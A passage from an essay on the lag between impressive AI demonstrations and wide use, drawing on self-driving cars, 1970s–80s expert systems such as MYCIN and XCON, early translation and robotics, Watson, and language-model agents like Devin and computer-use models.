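People still help the cars remotely. Karpathy suspected that they did so more than passengers realised, though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. The California data partly address this. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. VaMP's longest stretch without intervention in 1995 was about 100 miles, so a forecaster who counted only interventions might conclude that 30 years of work had achieved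 little.

The comparison mixes city streets with motorways and an average with a best run, but the larger difference is the kind of help each system needed. VaMP's safety driver had to be ready to take over at motorway speed, whereas a Waymo car can detect that it is stuck, stop, and wait for advice. Dickmanns's group had put a similar ability at the top of its list.

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, almost nine years after its staged video, with an employee in each car. Its cars rely only on cameras, and a single neural network turns the images into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried purely end-to-end systems of this kind and found they could not meet its safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since rivals could catch up quickly if it were wrong. Karpathy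 thinks Tesla's approach will be easier to expand.

Many other companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Uber, Argo AI and Cruise had all given impressive demonstrations. Waymo's six-year lag, from 2014 to 2020, comes from a company that survived, and a forecaster who applied it to a Cruise demonstration would have wrongly predicted a lasting service.

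### Forecasts and what happened

Carmakers and technology companies were most confident about self-driving around 2016. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found California's main research programme on automated driving, recalls in Scientific American's *'Self-Driving' Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that almost every major company was then predicting widespread deployment by 2020. By 2018, chief executives at Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Aurora were tempering their optimism.

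| Date and source of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers | Fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years | First paid driverless service after 25 years |
| 1997, highway consortium | Automated highway running by 2002 | Government withdrew funding within months |
| 2015, Pomerleau | Commercially available vehicles in 5 to 10 years | First paid driverless service after 5 years |
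| About 2016, most large companies | Widespread deployment by 2020 | A handful of prototypes without safety drivers |
| 2018, Waymo | Agreements to buy up to 82,000 cars | About 3,000 cars in March 2026 |

Pomerleau's 1995 forecast was more accurate than the companies' forecasts, although the source for it is his own recollection 20 years later. Waymo's agreements set upper limits and were not promises, but they suggest how large a fleet the company thought it might soon need.

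Some sceptics were wrong too. In August 2023, days after California approved round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco, a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete and about ten others stalled in a busy street when they lost contact with their operators. Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, called it insane to expand without a solution to rare situations. Cruise did fail in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and California suspended its permits. But Waymo expanded under the same approval and became safer than human drivers by the available measures. Marcus had identified a real obstacle, but a forecaster could not have predicted from that alone which company would overcome it.

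### When to start the clock

The date of the first paid driverless service is fairly clear, but the date of wide use depends on the definition. One possible threshold is half a million rides a week, which Waymo reached by March 2026. A stricter one is 1% of all miles driven in the US. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's four million miles a week comes to 208 million a year, or roughly one mile in 15,000.

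Reaching 1% would take about 154 times as much driving. If Waymo's mileage doubles every year, as it nearly did in California, it will reach 1% in a little over seven years, in 2033. If mileage grows by 50% a year, as the September rides did, it will take about 12 years, until 2038. Other companies could bring the date forward, and saturated cities or a serious accident could push it back.

| Starting demonstration | Years to first paid service (2020) | Years to half a million rides a week (2026) | Years to 1% of US miles (2033 to 2038) |
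|---|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's first vehicles, 1986 | 34 | 40 | 47 to 52 |
| Long motorway drives, 1995 | 25 | 31 | 38 to 43 |
| DARPA desert race, 2005 | 15 | 21 | 28 to 33 |
| Karpathy's ride, 2014 | 6 | 12 | 19 to 24 |

The lag to paid service can be 6 years or 34, depending only on the starting point. Two people may agree about every event in the table even if one says self-driving took "decades" and the other says "a few years". Karpathy would reject both the start and end dates, since he puts the start in the 1980s and would not consider the process finished until people no longer need driving licences.

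A sensible starting point is the first demonstration that covers the whole job a customer would pay for. In 1995, one car needed a person to work the pedals, and the other needed a person to decide when to change lanes. The 2005 vehicles drove alone, but through a desert without ordinary traffic. The 2014 ride was a complete trip through a real town, so six years is the most relevant figure for a demonstration of that kind.

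The right lag is much easier to choose in hindsight. A forecaster who applied a six-year lag to the 1995 drives would have expected driverless taxis in 2001. One who learned from that mistake and allowed 25 years after Karpathy's ride would have expected them in 2039. To choose well at the time, both would have needed to list the tasks people still did in each demonstration and judge how hard those tasks would be to automate.

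### Why it took so long

Much of the delay came from situations that are rare on any single trip but common across a large fleet. Marcus said in 2016 that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto, but engineers at Google had only recently got them to recognise leaves. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo compares its 270 million miles to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which works out to about 900,000 miles per lifetime. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, so about four times a week they should encounter something that a typical driver sees once in a lifetime.

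Karpathy calls the work of handling these cases a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes about the same effort. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, the four more nines needed to go from 90% to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years.

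Dolgov makes a harsher claim, according to the Summify account: each further nine takes ten times as much effort. For a fixed team with fixed methods, the fourth extra nine would then take a thousand times as long as the first, and Waymo could not have finished. His estimate makes sense only if better methods and more people offset most of the growing difficulty. A forecaster therefore has to consider how fast the tools are improving as well as how many nines are left.

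Cars need so many nines of reliability because a mistake can kill someone. Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at Waymo, told Axios that physical AI has no refresh button. A driverless service has to be safe on its first day in public, and proving that it is takes time. RAND estimated that the proof would require 275 million miles without a death. One accident can also badly damage a company, as Cruise's history shows.

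Regulation probably explains less of the lag. Waymo was already running a paid service in Arizona three years before California's 2023 decision, so California's rules did not stop it from starting elsewhere. They did affect how quickly it grew, since it needed the state's approval again in August 2026 before it could expand into Sacramento and San Diego.

Setting up operations took longer than a demonstration would suggest. Waymo maps its service areas in detail, cleans and charges its cars at depots, and employs people to respond to help requests from its cars. Winter weather requires heated sensors and new ways of controlling the car on slippery roads, which Dolgov said a better AI model would not provide by itself. He also said that before using its San Francisco driving system in London, the company would have to collect local data, adapt the system and test it again.

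Developers also replaced their methods several times. Early in 1995, Pomerleau abandoned the neural network he had spent years on and wrote the program that steered a car across America. Later developers did not adopt the automated highway's magnets. Waymo's system in Chandler used many small AI models for separate jobs. For the next generation, Waymo made AI the core of the whole system, which Dolgov called "the big discontinuous jump". Collison asked him whether Waymo could have succeeded in 2015 with today's knowledge, and Dolgov said no, because the necessary advances in AI and computing had not yet happened.

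This partly supports Dreyfus's objection to first steps. The software behind Karpathy's 2014 ride was not an early version of the software that now drives in 14 cities, and more work of the same kind might never have been enough. But Dolgov denied that the earlier work was a series of dead ends, and said that much of the difficulty lies in data and ways of measuring performance. Data and measurement methods can outlast any particular model. The 2014 ride was therefore better evidence about the team and the problem than about the method.

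### Whether software agents will take as long

This history may well mislead people about software agents. An agent that fails a test can try again within minutes, and a programmer can undo a bad change. A company can also give a new model to millions of customers in a day, without building cars, mapping streets or opening depots. If self-driving cars took decades mainly because crashes are dangerous and can't be undone, agents could get from demonstration to wide use much faster.

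Karpathy accepts this argument for casual programming but not for software that people depend on. A single mistake in such software can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he thinks the possible harm is almost unlimited. So the lag should vary by job. It should be longer for an agent that changes a bank's payment system unsupervised than for one that drafts a program for someone to test.

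Systems that assist a driver reached the market long before robotaxis because a person could correct their mistakes. Dolgov told Collison that an ordinary AI model for images and text, retrained to output a path for the car, already drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions. He said that might be enough for driver assistance but is orders of magnitude short of what a car needs to drive alone.

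Dolgov also doubts that assistance gradually turns into autonomy, because the hardest parts of building a driverless car barely come up while a person is supervising. Waymo's rivals dispute this, and Tesla's service is the main test of his view. If he is right, and the same holds for software, rapid adoption of supervised agents would be weak evidence about when companies will let them work alone.

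The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks long lags are normal, and in *Deployment at scale takes decades* he gives an example from his own work. In 1985, he and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed that a robot could correct its map when it recognised a place it had visited before. Hundreds of people worked on the idea over the next 20 years, but it took about 30 years to start becoming practical, with help from cheap graphics chips. Brooks advises readers to laugh at anyone who has a barely working laboratory demonstration and says it will change the world in two years.

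His advice would have served investors well in 2016. But he starts his example very early, with a paper that reported no experiments, and the example, like driving, involves machines that have to sense the physical world. It is much weaker evidence about a product that already works and needs only computing power to reach more customers.

Even in driving, expansion sped up once the service worked. Waymo took about eight years to reach its first four cities, but in early 2026 it opened to riders in four new ones on a single day.

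## What followed expert systems and other early AI demonstrations

Expert systems were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that gave professional advice. They are a closer comparison for today's software agents than self-driving cars are, because they didn't require anyone to build vehicles or map streets. Some matched specialists in careful tests, but most of the early commercial ones fell out of use within about five years.

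### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has two main parts, as *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules that the builders collect from specialists. The inference engine is a program that chains the rules, using the conclusion of one to satisfy the condition of another. Because the two parts are separate, a specialist can correct a rule without anyone rewriting the program.

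MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The program worked backwards from a goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the bacterium, so it searched for rules that could do that and prompted the doctor for any facts the rules could not supply.

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives one such rule. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (growing without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence" (0.6) that it is bacteroides. The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, not a probability. It expresses a specialist's judgement on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

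Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure about the oxygen (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three as its certainty in the whole condition. It then multiplied this by the rule's own factor, a step that the University of Texas' *Rule Certainty Factors* sets out:

certainty of bacteroides = min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.36

MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so 0.36 was enough to trigger a second rule. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) reproduces that rule, which lists drugs for bacteroides. Clindamycin and chloramphenicol have factors of 0.99, and erythromycin has 0.57. Other rules then removed drugs unsuitable for the patient. A full consultation took 50 or more questions.

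### MYCIN's blinded test

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program more carefully than most presenters test an AI agent now. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, deliberately including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers ran MYCIN, unmodified, on written summaries of the cases. Five Stanford faculty members, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any reference books they wanted. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

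Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that a computer had produced any of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
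| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but the best faculty member was only two ratings behind, with 50. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, although the student's low score accounts for about half of the variation. Eight opinions on the same case are not independent, so the test is closer to ten observations than to 80. MYCIN missed no infection in the ten cases, but an unbroken run of ten successes is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few and pointed to several hundred others on which the team had tried the program.

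The winning score of 65% also reflects how much the specialists disagreed. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin alone, as had four of the eight specialists. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's answer unacceptable. No computer could have checked which side was right, so choosing antibiotics was a hard task to verify.

A forecaster could take the study as good evidence that a program could choose drugs for meningitis from a written summary about as well as Stanford's specialists. The study did not test whether doctors would use the program.

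### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had stopped developing MYCIN by the time the results came out in 1979. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, they had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did.

In the study, somebody else had already gathered the facts about each patient. On a ward, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers to the program's questions. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, from the same book, reports that many of these answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or more. Most doctors were also content with how they already chose antibiotics, despite considerable evidence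 that they often chose badly.

The MYCIN team was losing two of the specialists who supplied its medical knowledge, and it struggled to get grants for extending the rules. Its computer scientists had noticed flaws in the program's design and preferred to start again. By 1984, new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date, so without updates a program that equalled the specialists in 1979 would have fallen behind them.

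The team's next system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy. Design began in July 1979, and less than two years later, by May 1981, it was in limited use at a clinic in the builders' own hospital at Stanford. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a paper form. The task was easier in one respect, because the clinic's treatment plans were already written down. But ONCOCIN's methods descended from MYCIN's, which suggests that MYCIN's main problem was how badly it fitted into a doctor's day.

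### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built VAX computers to customers' specifications, and someone had to work out which components each order needed. DEC had failed to write a conventional program for this, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, so it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His rule-based program, R1, which DEC called XCON, went into use in 1981. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy.

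If that accuracy applied to every order, XCON got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong. A hospital could not accept that error rate, but a computer company can usually fix a bad order by sending another part. XCON therefore needed much less reliability than a robotaxi does. DEC also both paid for XCON and benefited from it, whereas MYCIN would have taken up doctors' time to solve a problem few thought they had.

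The usual figure for XCON's savings is $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes it from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Middlesex University gives $25 million. DEC needed a large team to maintain XCON, but even the lower figure would pay for one.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993) describes maintenance as expensive and gives DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed annually.

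The difficulty of changing an expert system grows faster than its number of rules. MYCIN's 500 rules form about 125,000 pairs, while XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. In most pairs the two rules never affect each other, but whoever adds a rule has to find the ones it does affect or is affected by. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, although its staff found it increasingly hard to change. DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was rewriting the system in it.

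### How many commercial systems lasted

XCON is famous because it did so well, so it is a poor guide to how other expert systems performed. DuPont, the chemicals company, had 100 expert systems in use by 1988. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, they saved about $10 million a year in total, or an average of about $100,000 each. XCON saved about 400 times that average, based on the $40 million estimate.

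*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best available base rate. Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to an important subset of them. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse, and about a third were still thriving.

If companies dropped the same share of their remaining systems each year, losing two-thirds in five years would mean losing about 20% a year. Half would be gone in a little over three years.

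Gill found that managerial problems, more than technical or economic failure, explained why so many systems were short-lived. Users did not accept some systems, and companies lost the developers who understood others. Some projects stalled when they passed from development to maintenance, or lost support when the organisation's priorities changed. A forecaster in 1987 who checked only that a system worked and saved money would have missed most of the warning signs.

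A third is probably too high as a survival rate for impressive demonstrations in general, because Gill's systems had already made it into a catalogue of commercial applications, which MYCIN never did. If, for illustration, half of all convincing demonstrations led to a commercial system and a third of those lasted, the overall rate would be one in six. On the other hand, companies replace ordinary software too, and a system that paid for itself before the company switched it off was not a complete failure.

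*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more encouraging. It found published records of 440 systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. This is compatible with Gill's result, since a published record shows that a system entered use but not how long it stayed in use. People also have more reason to write about systems their colleagues like. In financial services around 1987, many systems described as operational turned out to be trials. However, the total number of systems in use could be higher than 440, since DuPont alone had 100.

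### Translation in 1954

Gill's managerial causes cannot explain what happened to the demonstrations of the 1950s and 1960s, because most of them never became products that anyone could abandon. The best known took place in New York on 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. Its publicity preceded the rapid growth Bar-Hillel described. Hutchins (2004) records in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules.

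The New York Times reported the story on its front page the next day. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) gave the vocabulary size but added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. The builders expected the device to improve communication greatly within a few years, especially in technical subjects. According to History of Information, some participants went further and said that machine translation would be solved within three to five years.

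Plumb was right about storage, but the obstacle was choosing the right meaning of a word. A 250-word dictionary could easily hold every word in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen. A larger dictionary makes such sentences harder because it adds meanings to choose between. The demonstration therefore provided evidence about the dictionary, which was easy to enlarge, but almost none about choosing the right meaning.

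Twelve years later, a US government advisory committee, ALPAC, reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. ALPAC was right about the near future, as Macklovitch's market figures from three decades later confirm.

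### SHRDLU and Shakey

Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that controlled a simulated arm in a world of coloured blocks and pyramids. A person could type an instruction to move a block, refer to it afterwards as "it", and ask why the program had moved something else first. SHRDLU handled these exchanges far better than earlier programs had handled English. But Winograd had described every object, property and action in its world, and nobody could do the same for an office or a kitchen. He later gave up the approach.

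Small worlds also made it hard to see how fast a search can grow. If a program can take ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans. With 50 actions and ten steps, there are nearly 10¹⁷, too many for any computer of the time to search without very good shortcuts. Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory booming when he visited as a student in 1974, but when he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled in a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

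In the late 1960s, the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot designed to plan its own movements through a few specially prepared rooms. In 1970, Life magazine introduced it as the "first electronic person". The magazine's reporter, Brad Darrach, wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but one historian of AI thought it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

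Muehlhauser collected further reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said the team had been changing computers during the visit and had shown Darrach nothing. Darrach also quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal.

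Anyone who revised a forecast because of the Life article was responding to a demonstration that apparently never took place. The real project was more modest, but it produced A*, a method programmers still use to find the shortest route. A* did not lead to a robot that could run errands in an ordinary building.

### How large the promises were

Stories like Shakey's contribute to a familiar account in which AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed each time. Muehlhauser reviewed the original forecasts and concluded that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

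Some early AI forecasts were as bold as their reputation suggests. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

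Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But he meant this as a technical possibility, and expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services and in handling rough or unpredictable surroundings. Researchers in general were also more cautious than this quote suggests. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

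Muehlhauser thinks that enthusiasm about expert systems in the 1980s was mainly about narrow tools that companies could sell. He knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power without relying on expert systems. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high. That same year, Fortune wrote that systems able to outperform experts routinely would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests".

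Muehlhauser calls this evidence mixed and notes that his collection of forecasts is not very diverse. Some of the evidence does point the other way. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own. Still, if he is broadly right, the boom of the 1980s does not count as a second failed prediction of human-level AI. It is better evidence about how long companies keep narrow tools, which people did overestimate. According to Gill, a market that forecasters had put at $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

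Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have seen through the early optimism himself. He thought Dreyfus's 1965 critique was largely correct for roughly the right reasons, and guessed that he would have found it compelling at the time. He could not be sure, because he read it knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

### Watson

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Unlike older expert systems, Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored each one using many statistical methods, and buzzed only when its confidence was high enough.

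IBM soon presented Watson as a future adviser to doctors, especially in cancer care. A quiz question has one short answer that usually appears somewhere in print, and a contestant who is unsure can stay silent. An oncologist has to recommend something for every patient, often from incomplete notes, and experts may disagree about the right choice, as MYCIN's eight judges did.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a Watson project and then shelved it, according to University of Texas auditors. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson's cancer adviser, which IBM's staff and partner doctors had trained largely on hypothetical patients. IBM had spent billions buying health data companies, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to Francisco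 Partners, an investment firm.

Watson's quiz victory was good evidence that a computer could answer factual questions worded in difficult language. A forecaster needed separate evidence from patients to give Watson a high chance of advising cancer doctors within a decade, and IBM had little of that evidence when it began selling the idea.

### What failed in each case

These cases failed in different ways, and in most of them somebody could have found the weak point early with an ordinary question.

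| Case | Main failure | Question that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM translation | The method did not extend | How does it choose between two meanings of a word? |
| SHRDLU | The method did not extend | How long would it take to describe a second, larger world? |
| Shakey | The method did not extend | Can it cross a building that nobody has prepared? |
| MYCIN | The task was not the job | Who types in the facts, and how long does it take? |
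| Watson in cancer care | The task was not the job | How do its recommendations compare with doctors' on real patients? |
| Most systems in Gill's survey | The organisation did not keep the system up | Who will update it when its developers leave? |

The categories overlap. MYCIN also lost its specialists and funding, and XCON might have ended up in the last row if DEC had been less willing to pay for 3,100 rule changes a year.

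The type of failure affects which forecast should change. When a method does not extend beyond its demonstration, the lag has no natural limit, because users need a different method that may not have been invented yet. In translation, the wait was about half a century. When the demonstrated task differs from the job users need done, the capability is real and choosing a more suitable job may shorten the wait, which was under two years for ONCOCIN. When an organisation lets a working system lapse, forecasters have no reason to lower their estimates of what AI can do, but they should lower their estimates of how many people will still be using it in five years.

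## What followed demonstrations by language-model agents

XCON would have needed hundreds of new rules to advise on antibiotics, whereas a language model can switch between such jobs with new instructions. Companies have usually begun selling these systems within two years of demonstrating them, often while the systems still failed most of the time. A forecaster therefore learns less from the date a system went on sale than from how its success rate changed afterwards.

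### Writing code, from GPT-3 to Copilot

In July 2020, developers with early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 posted clips of it turning a short description of a web page into working code. A year later, OpenAI measured this ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automated tests. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code, solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

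The clips made GPT-3 look much better at programming than it was, because web pages follow common patterns and users posted the attempts that worked. The clips were a better guide to what its successors could do. GPT-4 solved 67% of the same problems in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% in June 2024.

GitHub built Codex into Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and began charging for Copilot in June 2022. Copilot had 400,000 subscribers within a month, according to Contrary Research. Codex still got most HumanEval problems wrong at the first attempt, but a programmer could reject a bad suggestion in seconds. Scott Wu, who runs the start-up Cognition, measures progress by how much work a model can do before a person has to step in. According to a summary of his 2025 talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer, GPT-3 might manage a few words, while later models progressed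 to tasks that would take a person hours.

### AutoGPT

In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released a free program called AutoGPT. It gave GPT-4 a goal, had the model choose the next step, carried out that step and returned the result to the model. AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks. Users soon found that it often repeated the same step or lost track of the goal.

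That November, "GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" reported that AutoGPT completed about 14% of the benchmark's easiest tasks and almost none of the others, while people completed 92% overall. OpenAI began selling access to its own general agent, Operator, in January 2025. By late 2025, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about three-quarters of a public set of GAIA tasks. Such agents use much the same loop as AutoGPT, so the basic design was sound, but GPT-4 made too many mistakes to benefit from it.

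### Devin

Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. In one video, Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. This was about three times the previous best.

A month later, Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in detail. The client had asked for instructions on running image-recognition software on a cloud server, and Devin had not provided them. Brown also found that Devin had created some of the errors it fixed in the video.

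Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024, at $500 a month. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes ten tasks given to Devin at the AI company Liquid AI. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest, partly succeeded at another, and used $212 of credits.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a larger trial at Answer.AI, a research company. Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. It spent more than a day on a request that turned out to be impossible, inventing features that the hosting service did not have. In another case, a team member spent several hours trying to rescue Devin's work, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. The team was most concerned that it could not predict which tasks would succeed.

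Together, the two trials produced four full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%, almost exactly the rate Cognition had published. The close match is partly luck, since four successes in 30 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%. Even so, a customer who ignored the video and relied on the benchmark would have expected about three successes from Answer.AI's 20 tasks.

Devin still had satisfied customers despite its unreliability. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (April 2025), tuliren compared it to having three to five interns per engineer and called the $500 a good investment, but also wrote that AI failed as soon as a task became slightly more complex.

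By 2026, a Devin subscription cost $20 a month. West (2026), in *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3*, took the price cut as a sign that Devin had not lived up to its publicity, but competition and cheaper models could also explain it. Completing three of ten tasks is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, so the trial can't show whether Devin had improved.

Coding agents in general had improved. PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49.0% in October 2024 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% in November 2025. Devin can benefit directly from such gains because it uses other companies' models. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Devin's makers were adding the new model on launch day.

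### Claude learns to use a computer

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Developers could pay to use it the same day. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop programs, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. People generally completed 70% to 75%. It also described errors Claude made during demonstrations, such as accidentally stopping the screen recording, which lost the footage, and leaving a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

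The announcement also contained a good clue about what would follow. Anthropic had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the skill quickly carried over to other software. SHRDLU's builder, by contrast, had to describe every object in the program's world by hand.

By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 83.5% of a corrected version of OSWorld, more than people had managed on the original. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld but 75.7% on a version that also checks intermediate steps. Some recorded failures on such tests are grading errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checking program had rejected a valid answer.

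OSWorld's tasks take a person about two minutes, so a high score does not show that an agent can do an office worker's job. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes what it should do partway through. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

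In 20 months, the best agents went from completing 15–22% of two-minute tasks to completing about 21% of tasks 48 times as long. At that level of success, task length doubled roughly every 3.6 months, the same rate METR found in its November report. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the two versions of OSWorld test different skills. XLANG Lab also found that tasks people consider easy are often hard for agents, so length alone is an imperfect guide to difficulty.

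### How fast the price fell

A demonstration can also show a capability that works but costs too much to use. In December 2024, OpenAI presented results for its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. On puzzles the organisers had held back, o3 scored 75.7% in a cheaper mode and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that the cheaper mode cost $27 a puzzle, while paying a person cost about $5. It predicted that AI would become competitive fairly soon. OpenAI did not disclose the price of the expensive mode, but at 172 times the cheaper mode's price, it would be about $4,600 a puzzle. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* says the cheaper mode cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. At the same multiple,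 the expensive mode would have cost about $1.1 million.

ARC Prize later thought the expensive mode might have cost more than first estimated, about $30,000 a puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize based this figure on the price of o1-pro, which was OpenAI's most expensive model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the demonstration, at a small fraction of o1-pro's price, which made the original, lower estimate more plausible. However, The Decoder reported that the released model differed substantially from the demonstrated one, and it scored only 53% at its medium setting, so customers still could not buy the performance they had seen.

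Customers could buy that performance a year later. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. If the starting price was about $4,500 a puzzle, the cost of roughly equal performance had fallen almost 390-fold, or by half every six weeks. The $30,000 estimate would make the fall about 2,600-fold. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person.

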